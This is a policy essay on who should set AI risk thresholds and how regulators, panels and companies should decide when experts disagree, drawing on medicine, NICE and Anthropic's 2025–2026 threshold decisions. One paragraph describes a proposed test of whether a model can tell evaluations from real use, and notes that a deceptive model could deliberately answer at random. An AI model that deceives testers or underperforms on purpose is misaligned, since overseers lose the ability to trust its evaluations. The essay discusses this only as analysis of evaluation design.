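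AI evaluators face the same choice. Suppose a model clearly solves 52 of 100 hacking problems and partly solves another 16, and the capability threshold is 60. A strict grader reports 52 and a generous one reports 68, so the grader decides whether the model is over the threshold, perhaps without realizing it.

Gregor Betz defended the older ideal of value-free science in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). Betz argued that scientists can hedge their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt. The graders could report "between 52 and 68, depending on the treatment of partial solutions", which is true whatever anyone thinks of the consequences. A politician could then decide how cautious to be. Betz cited the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty as evidence that scientists can work this way.

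I find this persuasive for one choice but less so for a whole evaluation, which involves hundreds of choices. Nobody can report every combination, so evaluators have to decide which uncertainties are worth mentioning. Katie Steele (2012) similarly argued that scientists often have to fit their beliefs into a standard scale such as the IPCC's, and that when a belief falls between two categories, they have to choose which way to err.

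Still, Douglas and Betz agree more on practice than on theory. In Douglas's view, scientists may use values to help decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, but not as a substitute for evidence, and they should discuss those values openly. On either account, a grader should not quietly settle how cautious a whole country will be. A regulator could publish a rule for partial solutions before testing starts, and the graders could still report both totals.

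### Acceptable compared with what?

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that no level of risk is acceptable in itself. People choose between options, and the acceptable risk is whatever comes with the best one. Take three invented ways to handle a new model:

| Option | Yearly benefit | Expected yearly harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | $900 million | $300 million | $600 million |
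| Release to vetted customers | $700 million | $50 million | $650 million |
| Do not release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, $300 million of harm is unacceptable, even though the benefits are three times as large, because vetting customers is a better option. If vetting were impossible, the same harm would be acceptable, though someone who cared more about the victims than the customers might still reject it.

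Fixing a threshold in advance is awkward because a limit of $150 million, for example, would forbid general release even where no safer option existed. But a company that may reconsider its options each time can always find a comparison that makes its own product look best. A fixed limit is supposed to remove that temptation. One compromise is to fix the limit and allow exceptions only if someone outside the company approves them.

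Fischhoff and colleagues also compared three ways of finding an acceptable level of risk: asking professionals, copying the risks that society already accepts, and formally analysing costs and benefits. They concluded that none was good enough by itself. AI experts seem similarly undecided. Schuett and colleagues found almost equal, mild support for basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63 on a scale from −2 to 2), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). Their respondents were neutral (−0.02) about using the risks people seem to accept in everyday activities such as driving.

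### Companies, agencies, legislatures and international bodies

The best argument for letting developers decide is that they know most about their models and can change a bad test within days. Their customers also agree to terms of use. But the victims of a cyberattack may never have been customers, and competition discourages companies from being strict. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies stated that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Outsiders therefore have little reason to assume that this pressure doesn't affect a company's threshold.

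An **expert agency** can combine knowledge with a legal mandate. A legislature creates it, courts can review its decisions, and its staff can work on one subject for years. Most countries regulate aircraft and medicines this way, and I think it has the strongest record of the candidates. Its weakness is that it may depend on industry for information and future jobs, or on politicians for its survival. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, notes that the American government's AI testing centre has already changed its name twice and still sits inside the Commerce Department. An agency whose department also promotes the industry would find it hard to set a limit that hurt it.

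**Legislatures** have the clearest claim to represent the public, and voters can remove their members. But an election covers hundreds of issues at once, so a government can win even if most voters disagree with it about AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration has rejected a slowdown. The polls used different wording, and they don't show what yearly chance of an epidemic people would accept. Still, this disagreement suggests that winning an election is weak evidence of public consent to a particular level of AI risk.

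Legislatures are also slow, and they answer only to their own voters. If a model released in California helps to start an epidemic, people in Kenya may die of it without having had a vote there. This is the argument for giving the decision to **international bodies**. But these bodies represent governments, some of them unelected, and requiring every government's consent gives each one a veto, as with the approval of IPCC summaries.

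The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested two separate processes. A UN process involving governments could give scientific findings political legitimacy, while independent scientists outside it could produce a faster yearly assessment of advanced AI. It reasoned that a purely technical UN panel might produce diluted findings and have little of the legitimacy that comes from including every country. This separation is sensible for assessing evidence, but it leaves open who would use the evidence to set a limit on risk.

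### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery, usually balanced by age, sex and region, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. *Patient and public involvement*, a paper on health policy, compares such people to a jury. Doctors, companies and patients all have a stake in health policy decisions, so decision-makers sometimes want the views of people who don't.

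*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post from August 2026, argues that assemblies are especially well suited to deciding how much risk a society will bear. Their slowness matters less for this task because members do not have to diagnose a technical emergency. This fits the argument about values and expertise, since an assembly could decide how much harm is tolerable and leave the measurements to specialists.

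The main objection is that nobody authorised the randomly chosen members. Voters can help to remove a bad legislator, but they have no such power over 100 strangers whom a computer picked. The organisers also choose the question and the teachers. *Earning a social license for transformative AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes that 100 Americans serve two-year terms and choose among sets of principles for AI systems after a three-month course. A course that long would answer some doubts about laypeople's competence, but experts from government and industry would compile it, and AI companies would supply some of the principles on offer.

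In September 2026, the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang proposed a worldwide assembly. Their essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, starts from the fear that whoever slows down first will lose. They compare the situation to a "stag hunt", where hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone. All the hunters prefer the stag, but one who distrusts the others will settle for a hare.

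Whether a country slows down can depend on how much it trusts others to do the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A country should then slow down only if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to do so too, because 4 × 0.75 = 3. Better assurance that the other will slow down could therefore change its decision without any threat of force.

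Landemore and Tang say that assurance needs both verification and a witness whom every side believes. Outside evaluators could provide some verification. But if AI companies engage the evaluators and also write the risk thresholds, rival companies have little reason to be reassured, and rival governments have even less. Landemore and Tang want the assembly to be independent of companies and national governments, and to represent the diversity of humanity.

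The strongest part of the proposal is that criticism of company thresholds. The proposal is weaker if the race is not a stag hunt. If racing against a slower rival were worth 5 in the example, each country would race even if it were certain the other would slow down, and no witness could help. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead that might ruin everyone is worth less than a shared slowdown. President Trump appears to disagree. Hendrix quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". An assembly would also have to persuade Washington and Beijing that its members could speak freely, even those living under governments that punish dissent.

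A month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore had suggested a faster method that relied on AI companies. The companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and never do. Smaller groups would then debate the resulting draft online, and national assemblies, a global assembly and perhaps referendums would revise it over several years. Landemore concedes that AI models may distort what people tell them, and that the first draft would have limited legitimacy because chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity. The final text would not be legally binding but would gain force gradually, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

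Companies have run similar consultations before. In 2022, Meta held online discussions about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans. Neither exercise involved choosing a tolerable number of deaths. A company that runs a consultation on its own risk limits also has the same conflict of interest as one that hires its own evaluators.

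Most of these plans leave the assembly's power vague. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) included a modest option, in which regional panels and public delegates would comment on scientific reports and summits. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed a much stronger role, in which a worldwide assembly would join or replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board. This could let the assembly block decisions, but only at OpenAI.

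### What happened to NICE's Citizens Council

Britain has tried a standing version of this idea. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the health service in England should pay for, mainly by comparing their cost with the years of healthy life they add. According to *NICE and Fair*, a history of its policies, NICE acknowledged in 2002 that it had "no particular legitimacy to determine the social values" of the people it served. NICE set up a Citizens Council in response.

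The council had 30 members, who roughly matched the British population, according to NICE's then chair in Haslam (2016), *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements*. It met like a jury to answer one question at a time. In January 2008, for example, NICE asked the council whether and how its committees should take the severity of a disease into account. Staff wrote up each meeting and presented the report to NICE's board, which made the decisions.

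The council had some influence. In 2005 it helped NICE draw up 13 principles on social values, which then guided the committees that judged individual treatments. An AI regulator would want a citizens' panel to do something similar, giving general guidance on values that experts can apply to particular cases.

But *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* found no evidence that the council had met since 2015. In January 2020, NICE replaced the document on social values with new principles, which *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* found were not transparent. The council's successor, NICE Listens, holds occasional workshops. NICE recruited 28 people for one on health inequalities in 2021 and 23 for another on the environment in 2022.

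The Social Agency, a research firm, later ran four workshops on how much extra weight NICE should give to severe diseases, and reported that its main difficulty was making such a technical subject accessible. Laypeople know what it means to be very ill, but they would have more trouble judging what a score on a hacking test implies. This is another reason to ask them how much harm is tolerable and leave the interpretation of test scores to others.

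NICE had long treated £20,000 to £30,000 as a reasonable price for an added year of healthy life, the figure that most directly expresses a value judgement. In December 2025, the British government agreed to raise this to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of a deal with the United States on drug prices. An elected government has a better claim to set that figure than 30 volunteers do. NICE's citizens' council is a weak precedent for public control of an AI threshold, because it could only advise, answered questions that NICE had chosen, and met only as long as NICE wanted it to. A law could prevent the last problem by requiring regular meetings, and could also require a published reply to every recommendation.

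### What AI experts want

The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed in September and October 2024 preferred a mixture of all these candidates:

| Who should set thresholds? | Average, from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments only | −0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
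| AI companies only | −1.43 |

Support for mixed panels may be high partly because the idea is vague. It does not specify who would vote or what would happen if the companies and the affected people disagreed, so respondents could imagine whichever arrangement they liked. Their firm rejection of company control is more informative because that option is clear and resembles what happens now.

Respondents also rated who should provide input. Academic and research institutions received the highest rating, 1.43, and the public received the lowest, 0.66. About a quarter of the respondents who gave their sector were academics, who might be expected to value academic advice. Some respondents worried that laypeople lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. That concern is reasonable for input on test scores but weak for input on how much harm is tolerable, and the survey did not ask about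 the two separately.

The claim that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set scored an average of 1.54, the second highest among 98 statements. The concern that companies may downplay risks to stay under a threshold scored 1.44.

People from the private sector agreed less strongly than everyone else that a company should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50, against 1.33) and that weak tests make thresholds hard to set (0.67, against 1.46). They leaned against using training compute to pick out models for scrutiny (−0.17, against 0.79) and against separate thresholds for openly available models (−0.42, against 0.52), and did not favour deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08, against 0.70). Self-interest or experience of running the tests could explain some of these differences. Schuett and colleagues published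 only the five largest clear differences, and none concerned who should set thresholds, so the results don't show whether people in industry trusted companies more.

The sample limits what anyone can conclude from the survey. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people, mostly from an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. Of these, 166 took part and 116 finished, and between 126 and 128 answered the questions on who should set thresholds. Only 22% of those who gave their sector worked in the private sector, and nearly half of those who gave a country lived in the United States or Britain. The researchers also acknowledge that they largely took thresholds for granted in the questionnaire. Even if the sample had been perfect, experts' approval of a body would not make it legitimate.

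### What medicine knows about conflicts of interest

Doctors who write guidelines often have ties to the companies whose products they judge. Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues (2002) surveyed doctors who had worked on 44 guidelines, and 59% of the 100 who replied had ties to companies whose drugs their own guideline considered. Only 7% thought these ties had influenced their own recommendations, but 19% thought ties had influenced their co-authors'. These answers are hard to reconcile, probably because people are better at seeing bias in others than in themselves.

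Disclosure is incomplete as well. Jennifer Neuman and colleagues (2011) checked 288 members of panels on diabetes and cholesterol and found that 52% had financial conflicts of interest. Of the 73 who had formally declared no conflicts, eight had one. Conflicts were much rarer on government-sponsored panels (16%) than on others (69%), which suggests that organisers can find independent members when they try.

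It is harder to show that the ties change the advice. A systematic review by Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020) found that guidelines whose authors had financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to favour the product, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so the true effect could be zero. Adding advisory reports, opinion pieces and reviews left the ratio at 1.26 and narrowed the interval to 1.09 to 1.44. This association could also arise because companies hire people who already like their products.

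Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) examined votes on expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on drugs. Members with financial ties only to the company under review voted in its favour about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members without ties. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias.

Medical bodies have responded with rules on conflicts of interest. In 2011, the US Institute of Medicine recommended that people with conflicts make up only a minority of a guideline panel and never chair it. The Guidelines International Network (2015) would let conflicted experts share their knowledge but keep them out of decisions on the direction and strength of a recommendation.

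Disclosure alone may backfire. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) paid advisers to help other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, and those paid for high guesses suggested about $20. When advisers paid for high guesses had to disclose how they were paid, they suggested about $24, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the increase.

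### Too few independent experts

These rules assume that a panel can find enough qualified people without conflicts of interest. In AI, many of those with the best information work for the companies whose models they would judge. Kornbluh puts Anthropic's valuation on going public at $1.5 trillion, enough to make hundreds of its employees worth more than $100 million each. If a strict threshold cut the share price by 5%, an employee with $100 million in shares would lose $5 million, far more than any panel's attendance fee.

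Outside experts often depend on developers too. An evaluator may need a company's permission to see unreleased models, as METR did to see Anthropic's internal data, and may not be invited back after a harsh report. University researchers may want computing power, grants or jobs from developers. Many AI safety groups face the opposite pressure because they rely on donors who already believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. A panel should disclose those ties as well.

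Pham-Kanter's finding about ties to several companies is less reassuring for AI than for medicine. Competing drug companies want opposite verdicts on the same product, so an adviser's ties to them may cancel out. AI developers, however, may all want a lenient threshold if it binds the whole industry.

Excluding every expert with a conflict of interest would be simple, but it could leave a panel without knowledge it needs. Suppose nine experts estimate the yearly harm that a model would add, and the limit is $250 million. Four work for developers and estimate $50 million, $80 million, $100 million and $100 million. The other five estimate $200 million, $250 million, $300 million, $300 million and $400 million. The median of all nine is $200 million, which is under the limit, but excluding the developers' employees raises it to $300 million, which is over. The employees may have given lower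 estimates to protect their shares, or because they know about a safeguard that the outsiders don't.

The network's rule for medical guidelines would suit this case. The employees would present their evidence, answer questions and leave before the vote, and the panel would publish both medians. If there was a better safeguard, the outsiders could examine it and lower their estimates. It would also be useful to know if the employees could not explain the gap.

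Recusal doesn't help if outside evaluators can see only what a company chooses to show them. Legal powers to demand information, such as those the European Commission now has over general-purpose models, make evaluators less dependent on a developer's goodwill. But the Commission still needs people who can tell whether a company's answer is complete, and many of those people have worked for a developer or want to.

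## Deciding when experts disagree or cannot rule out danger

Even a well-run, properly authorised panel can fail to give a regulator a clear answer. Five members may think a model is safe to release, while four think it is dangerous or say they cannot tell. The regulator then needs a rule, settled beforehand, for who must prove what, how to proceed if nobody can, and when the panel must look again.

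When experts disagree, the burden of proof alone can decide whether a model is released. Suppose a panel splits five to four on whether a model is dangerous. The model will be released if the regulator needs a consensus that it is dangerous before restricting it, but delayed if the developer needs a consensus that it is safe before releasing it.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Sometimes experts do not have to agree on a probability, because every figure they consider plausible leads to the same decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $10 billion. If p is the probability of that loss without the safeguard, the safeguard is worth buying when

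p × $10 billion > $10 million, or p > 0.1%

If a precaution is worth buying whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%, an expert who estimates the risk at 0.3% and one who estimates it at 5% should both buy it. The panel then has to agree only on whether the risk is above 0.1%, which is easier than agreeing on a figure but not always possible. For example, the forecasters who estimated the yearly chance of a major epidemic gave figures spread widely on both sides of 0.1%.

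The rule produces many false alarms even when it works. A regulator who required the safeguard for 1,000 models, each with a 0.1% risk, would impose $10 billion in costs and expect to prevent one loss. The other 999 safeguards would look like a waste of money afterwards.

The calculation becomes less reliable when nobody knows how large the loss would be. If estimates range from $1 billion to $100 billion, the break-even probability ranges from 1% down to 0.01%. Two experts who both put the chance of an accident at 0.1% could then disagree about whether the safeguard is worth its cost.

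Most safeguards also work only part of the time and have costs beyond their price. If this one prevents a fifth of the losses, the break-even probability rises to 0.5%. If it also blocks legitimate research worth $40 million, its total cost is $50 million and the break-even probability is 2.5%, 25 times the original figure. An expert who estimates the probability at 0.3% would now reject the safeguard.

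The rule also ignores the option of waiting. Suppose publishing a model for anyone to download would bring $100 million in benefits but carries a 1% chance of a $5 billion loss. The expected gain from publishing now is $50 million. If a six-month test would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, and the delay costs $20 million, testing first raises the expected gain to $79 million (0.99 × $100 million − $20 million). Waiting matters so much here because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Developers that keep a model on their own servers can withdraw it, so they have less reason to wait.

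### The average, the upper end or a minority

When some experts put the risk above the threshold and others put it below, the regulator has to decide how much weight to give the higher estimates. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, describe two ways to judge a model's uplift, or how much it helps attackers. A developer can check whether the average uplift is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval is.

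Suppose the threshold is 25 percentage points. In a trial, novices with the model succeed 15 points more often than novices without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 28. The model passes if judged by the average but fails if judged by the upper end of the interval. When the interval includes the threshold, as it does here, Raman and colleagues would respond with a larger study. Four times as many participants would roughly halve the width of the interval. If the average stayed at 15, the new interval would be about 8.5 to 21.5, and the model would pass both tests. Judging by the upper end therefore rewards a developer for testing thoroughly, which judging by the average does not do, because a small trial can produce the same average as a large one.

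This works less well for expert judgement, because recruiting more experts does not necessarily narrow their disagreement. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the most likely value of the estimate for the best AI of late 2025 was under a $150 million limit, but the upper end was far over it. Where experts know very little, a rule based on the upper end of their estimates would forbid nearly everything.

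A minority trigger counts objections instead. For example, a regulator could require extra safeguards whenever three of ten panellists put the risk above the limit. This is useful if only some panellists are likely to recognise a particular danger. The table assumes that each panellist has a 40% chance of objecting to a dangerous model and a 10% chance of objecting to a safe one, independently of the others:

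| Objections needed | Chance of catching a dangerous model | Chance of a false alarm about a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 99% | 65% |
| 3 of 10 | 83% | 7% |
| 6 of 10 | 17% | 0.01% |

On these figures, a majority vote would fail to stop most dangerous models, and a single veto would stop most safe ones. Real panellists share sources and mistakes, so requiring three objections would probably work less well than it does in the table.

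Panellists can gain influence over a mean by exaggerating their estimates, but not over a minority trigger. However, anyone who gets three allies onto the panel can set off the trigger. An objection should therefore count only if the panellist gives written reasons that competent colleagues consider defensible, even if they disagree, and someone outside the panel should settle disputes about which objections qualify. It would also help if three objections led to something modest, such as a 60-day delay and an outside review, so that a false alarm does little harm.

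### The Berkeley recommendations

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose that regulators decide how much harm is acceptable and that developers bear the burden of proving, with documented evidence, that their models stay within that limit. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, because the data for perfect ones may not arrive in time.

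They recommend a margin of safety, so that a threshold takes effect at a "substantial" increase in danger, before a "severe" one. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they suggest several tests for a substantial increase. One is whether a model raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points at any stage of an attack. Another is whether it takes a non-expert halfway to an expert's performance, provided the gain is at least ten points. They consider the margin especially important for models that anyone can download.

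The 25-point test can miss a large increase in attackers' success. If a model raises their success rate from 1% to 20%, they succeed twenty times as often, but the increase is only 19 points, which is below the threshold. In the earlier fraud example, the regulator would not tolerate even a rise from 1% to 3%. One of the other tests might catch such a model, but a safety margin in test results does not guarantee that harm will stay well below the tolerable level.

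Raman and colleagues also propose a threshold for deception of testers by a model, which is very hard to measure. Since nobody can reliably detect such deception, they would test whether the model can tell an evaluation from real use. Guessing would be right half the time. If a model were right at least 60% of the time, they would stop scaling it up and distrust its other test results, unless there was strong evidence that it was aligned. They have little confidence in the exact figure, partly because a deceptive model could deliberately answer this test at random.

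Critics of precaution object that it can justify almost any restriction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that regulation and inaction both carry risks, so a principle that forbids taking risks forbids every option. Delaying an AI model could, for instance, delay a medicine it would have helped develop.

The cost-loss rule has the same problem when the possible loss is enormous. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people and a regulator values each life at $1 million, a $10 million safeguard is worth buying at a probability of one in 800 million, which no panel can distinguish from zero. A regulator following the rule would then approve any restriction at that price, as long as somebody could describe a way for everyone to die that the restriction might prevent.

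Raman and colleagues limit their precaution by saying that a detectable increase in risk is not automatically intolerable, and that crossing some thresholds should lead to more risk management instead of a halt. But they also call intolerable risks "absolute", meaning that no benefit could justify them, and they define these risks to include severe harm from "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". An absolute limit needs a much narrower definition, since many people would say that television has altered values and norms in unwelcome ways.

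For other risks, a regulator could ask objectors to explain, in a way other specialists find plausible, how the model could cause the harm, and to count the harm from delay. Someone would still have to state how likely a catastrophe must be before precaution applies. GRADE's exception for catastrophic harm in medicine does not specify this either.

### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic had to make this kind of decision when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time had a threshold for models that could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying weapons such as viruses or nerve agents. The company had concluded that its previous model was far enough below this threshold, but it could not determine whether Claude Opus 4 was too.

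Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the new model did clearly better on tests related to these weapons, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some of the outside specialists who tried to misuse it reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model needed stronger protections, so it activated those protections while it continued testing.

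By Anthropic's own account, its policy required stronger protections for any model that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic had not shown this for its model, so the policy required the protections, although the company presented them as a choice to err on the side of caution. OpenAI used similar reasoning in its first announcement about Astra's cyber abilities, in August 2026.

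The precaution imposed a fairly small burden. It relied mainly on AI classifiers that screened users' requests and the model's answers and blocked a narrow range of material, initially only on biological weapons. The classifiers added what Anthropic called moderate computing costs and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, though vetted organisations could get exemptions. The company also tightened security to make the model harder to steal. On the same evidence, a rule against releasing any model whose danger nobody could rule out would have been far more burdensome.

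The later laboratory trial with novices found no significant benefit from AI models of about the same period, so the new protections may have been stricter than Claude Opus 4 needed. That would not make the decision a mistake, because a sensible cost-loss rule leads to many unnecessary safeguards, and an eight-week trial of a few tasks could not show that the model was harmless in every other use.

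Two weaknesses are harder to excuse. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it found that the model was below the threshold, but its announcement gave no date for deciding. The protections also did not cover everyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing the company's August 2026 risk report, that the filters were off for contractors for eleven months. Estimates of how much harm a safeguard prevents should allow for such lapses.

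### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met a different threshold, the one for automated research that doubles the pace of AI progress. The company can meet it by either observing or expecting such a doubling. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how the company's wording changed as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and METR published its own findings in the middle of this:

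| Date in 2026 | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic | AI is speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two |
| 2 November | Anthropic | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Its newest released model has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
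| 10 November | Anthropic | It has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

METR had unusual access to Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated from a combined index of benchmark scores that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

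The central estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold of two, but the upper end is well above it, so whether the threshold has been crossed depends on the decision rule. The phrase "observe or expect" does not specify how sure the company must be, so two careful people could reach opposite verdicts from the same estimate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's published assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

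The same problem had arisen in August. Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure over two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

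Describing 1.97 as "less than two" is correct, but it obscures how close the company was to its own threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. A rule based on the majority's view would have counted the threshold as uncrossed in July, while a rule that let a minority trigger it might have counted it as crossed.

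Companies have a good reason to act on expectations: benchmark results show how fast research was going some months ago, so a company that waits for them may respond too late. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened.

But an expectation is much harder for outsiders to check than an observation. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Zinner notes that the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models, which a reader would need to judge a decision based on expectation. In its filing, Anthropic did not identify the future models it had in mind or state how much acceleration it expected from them.

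Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers speed up. This is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, because publishing the methods behind faster AI research could spread the danger the threshold is meant to address. However, the company could show the evidence to a regulator without publishing it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for what METR saw.

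The two Anthropic decisions also had very different consequences, which matters because an early warning is much less useful if nobody has decided how to respond to it. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out danger, so it applied specified protections before releasing the model. In 2026, it said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting its threshold. Its policy includes plans to record critical development work, improve security and test its models more thoroughly, but it does not commit the company to taking the stricter measures alone.

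### Revising a threshold

Panels and companies should sometimes revise a threshold, including to make it more lenient. If nobody could relax a limit, people would hesitate to set a strict one. But it is hard to tell a revision based on new evidence from one that a company makes because its next model is about to exceed the threshold.

A threshold can move because the estimate of harm has changed or because the amount of harm tolerated has changed. Suppose a regulator tolerates $150 million of added harm a year, and experts think a model that scored 60 on a hacking test would cause that much. If a new trial shows that the harm reaches $150 million only at a score of 70, moving the threshold to 70 responds to the evidence and leaves the tolerance unchanged. Now suppose there is no new trial, a company's latest model scores 64, and the company moves its threshold to 65 because competitors have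 similar models. The company has raised the amount of harm it will tolerate, whatever technical reason it gives.

On 14 May 2025, according to its log of policy changes, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that its stronger security standard had to stop. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. This timing can raise suspicion but doesn't prove a bad motive, and the company may have had good reasons to think the original requirement was unrealistic. Still, the change would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it when no model was close to needing the standard.

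The July 2026 change to the threshold for automated research is similar. Anthropic excluded cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing down. A month later, it reported that AI had been a key factor in keeping its faster trends going, which sounds a lot like the excluded case. But the company published its reasoning, and in November it declared the revised threshold met without waiting to observe a doubling from current models, which suggests that avoiding the threshold was not its only aim.

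Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to find a way round a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to be careful with a model that seems dangerous even if it has not crossed one. Mowshowitz thinks their recent decisions have mostly been good, but would still require much stronger reasons for changing a rule in response to a pending event, and would have companies accept some real disadvantages from following rules they have come to think are wrong. This seems right, because commitments constrain a company very little if it keeps only the ones it still agrees with.

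Stricter limits could take effect at once and more lenient ones only after a fixed delay, such as six months, so that a company could not relax a limit for a model it was about to release. The company could also apply the old and new limits to its last few models and publish both sets of results. Regular review dates would make it less likely that every revision happened just before a launch. An emergency exception might still be necessary, but somebody outside the company should have to approve it.

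When a company publishes dated reasons for changing its thresholds or goals, readers can compare each change with what the company knew at the time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists recent changes to the company's thresholds near the beginning, and its safety roadmap has a dated log of changed goals. In one entry, Anthropic explained that it had come to doubt that isolated computer networks would be feasible within the next one to two years. Because the entry gives a specific reason instead of just announcing "updated priorities", readers can disagree with it or check in two years whether it was true.

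Recorded dissent shows how close a decision was. If Anthropic's public report in August had included the private remark that the acceleration might plausibly exceed a factor of two, November's announcement would have been less surprising. A record also lets people check later which panel members were right, and whether a threshold moved because members changed their minds or because different people joined. Researchers still cannot fully separate these two explanations for the shifts in the IPCC's burning embers diagrams.

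Outside reviewers can test whether the evidence supports a company's conclusion, which is separate from whether the conclusion is true. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, partly because the company had relied on a small survey of how its staff used the model. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended that readers use the original to see what it thought of the report as first received.

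The value of a review depends on its terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact anything. It did neither, but readers know this only because the reviewers disclosed it. A less scrupulous company could use the same veto to keep the review secret.
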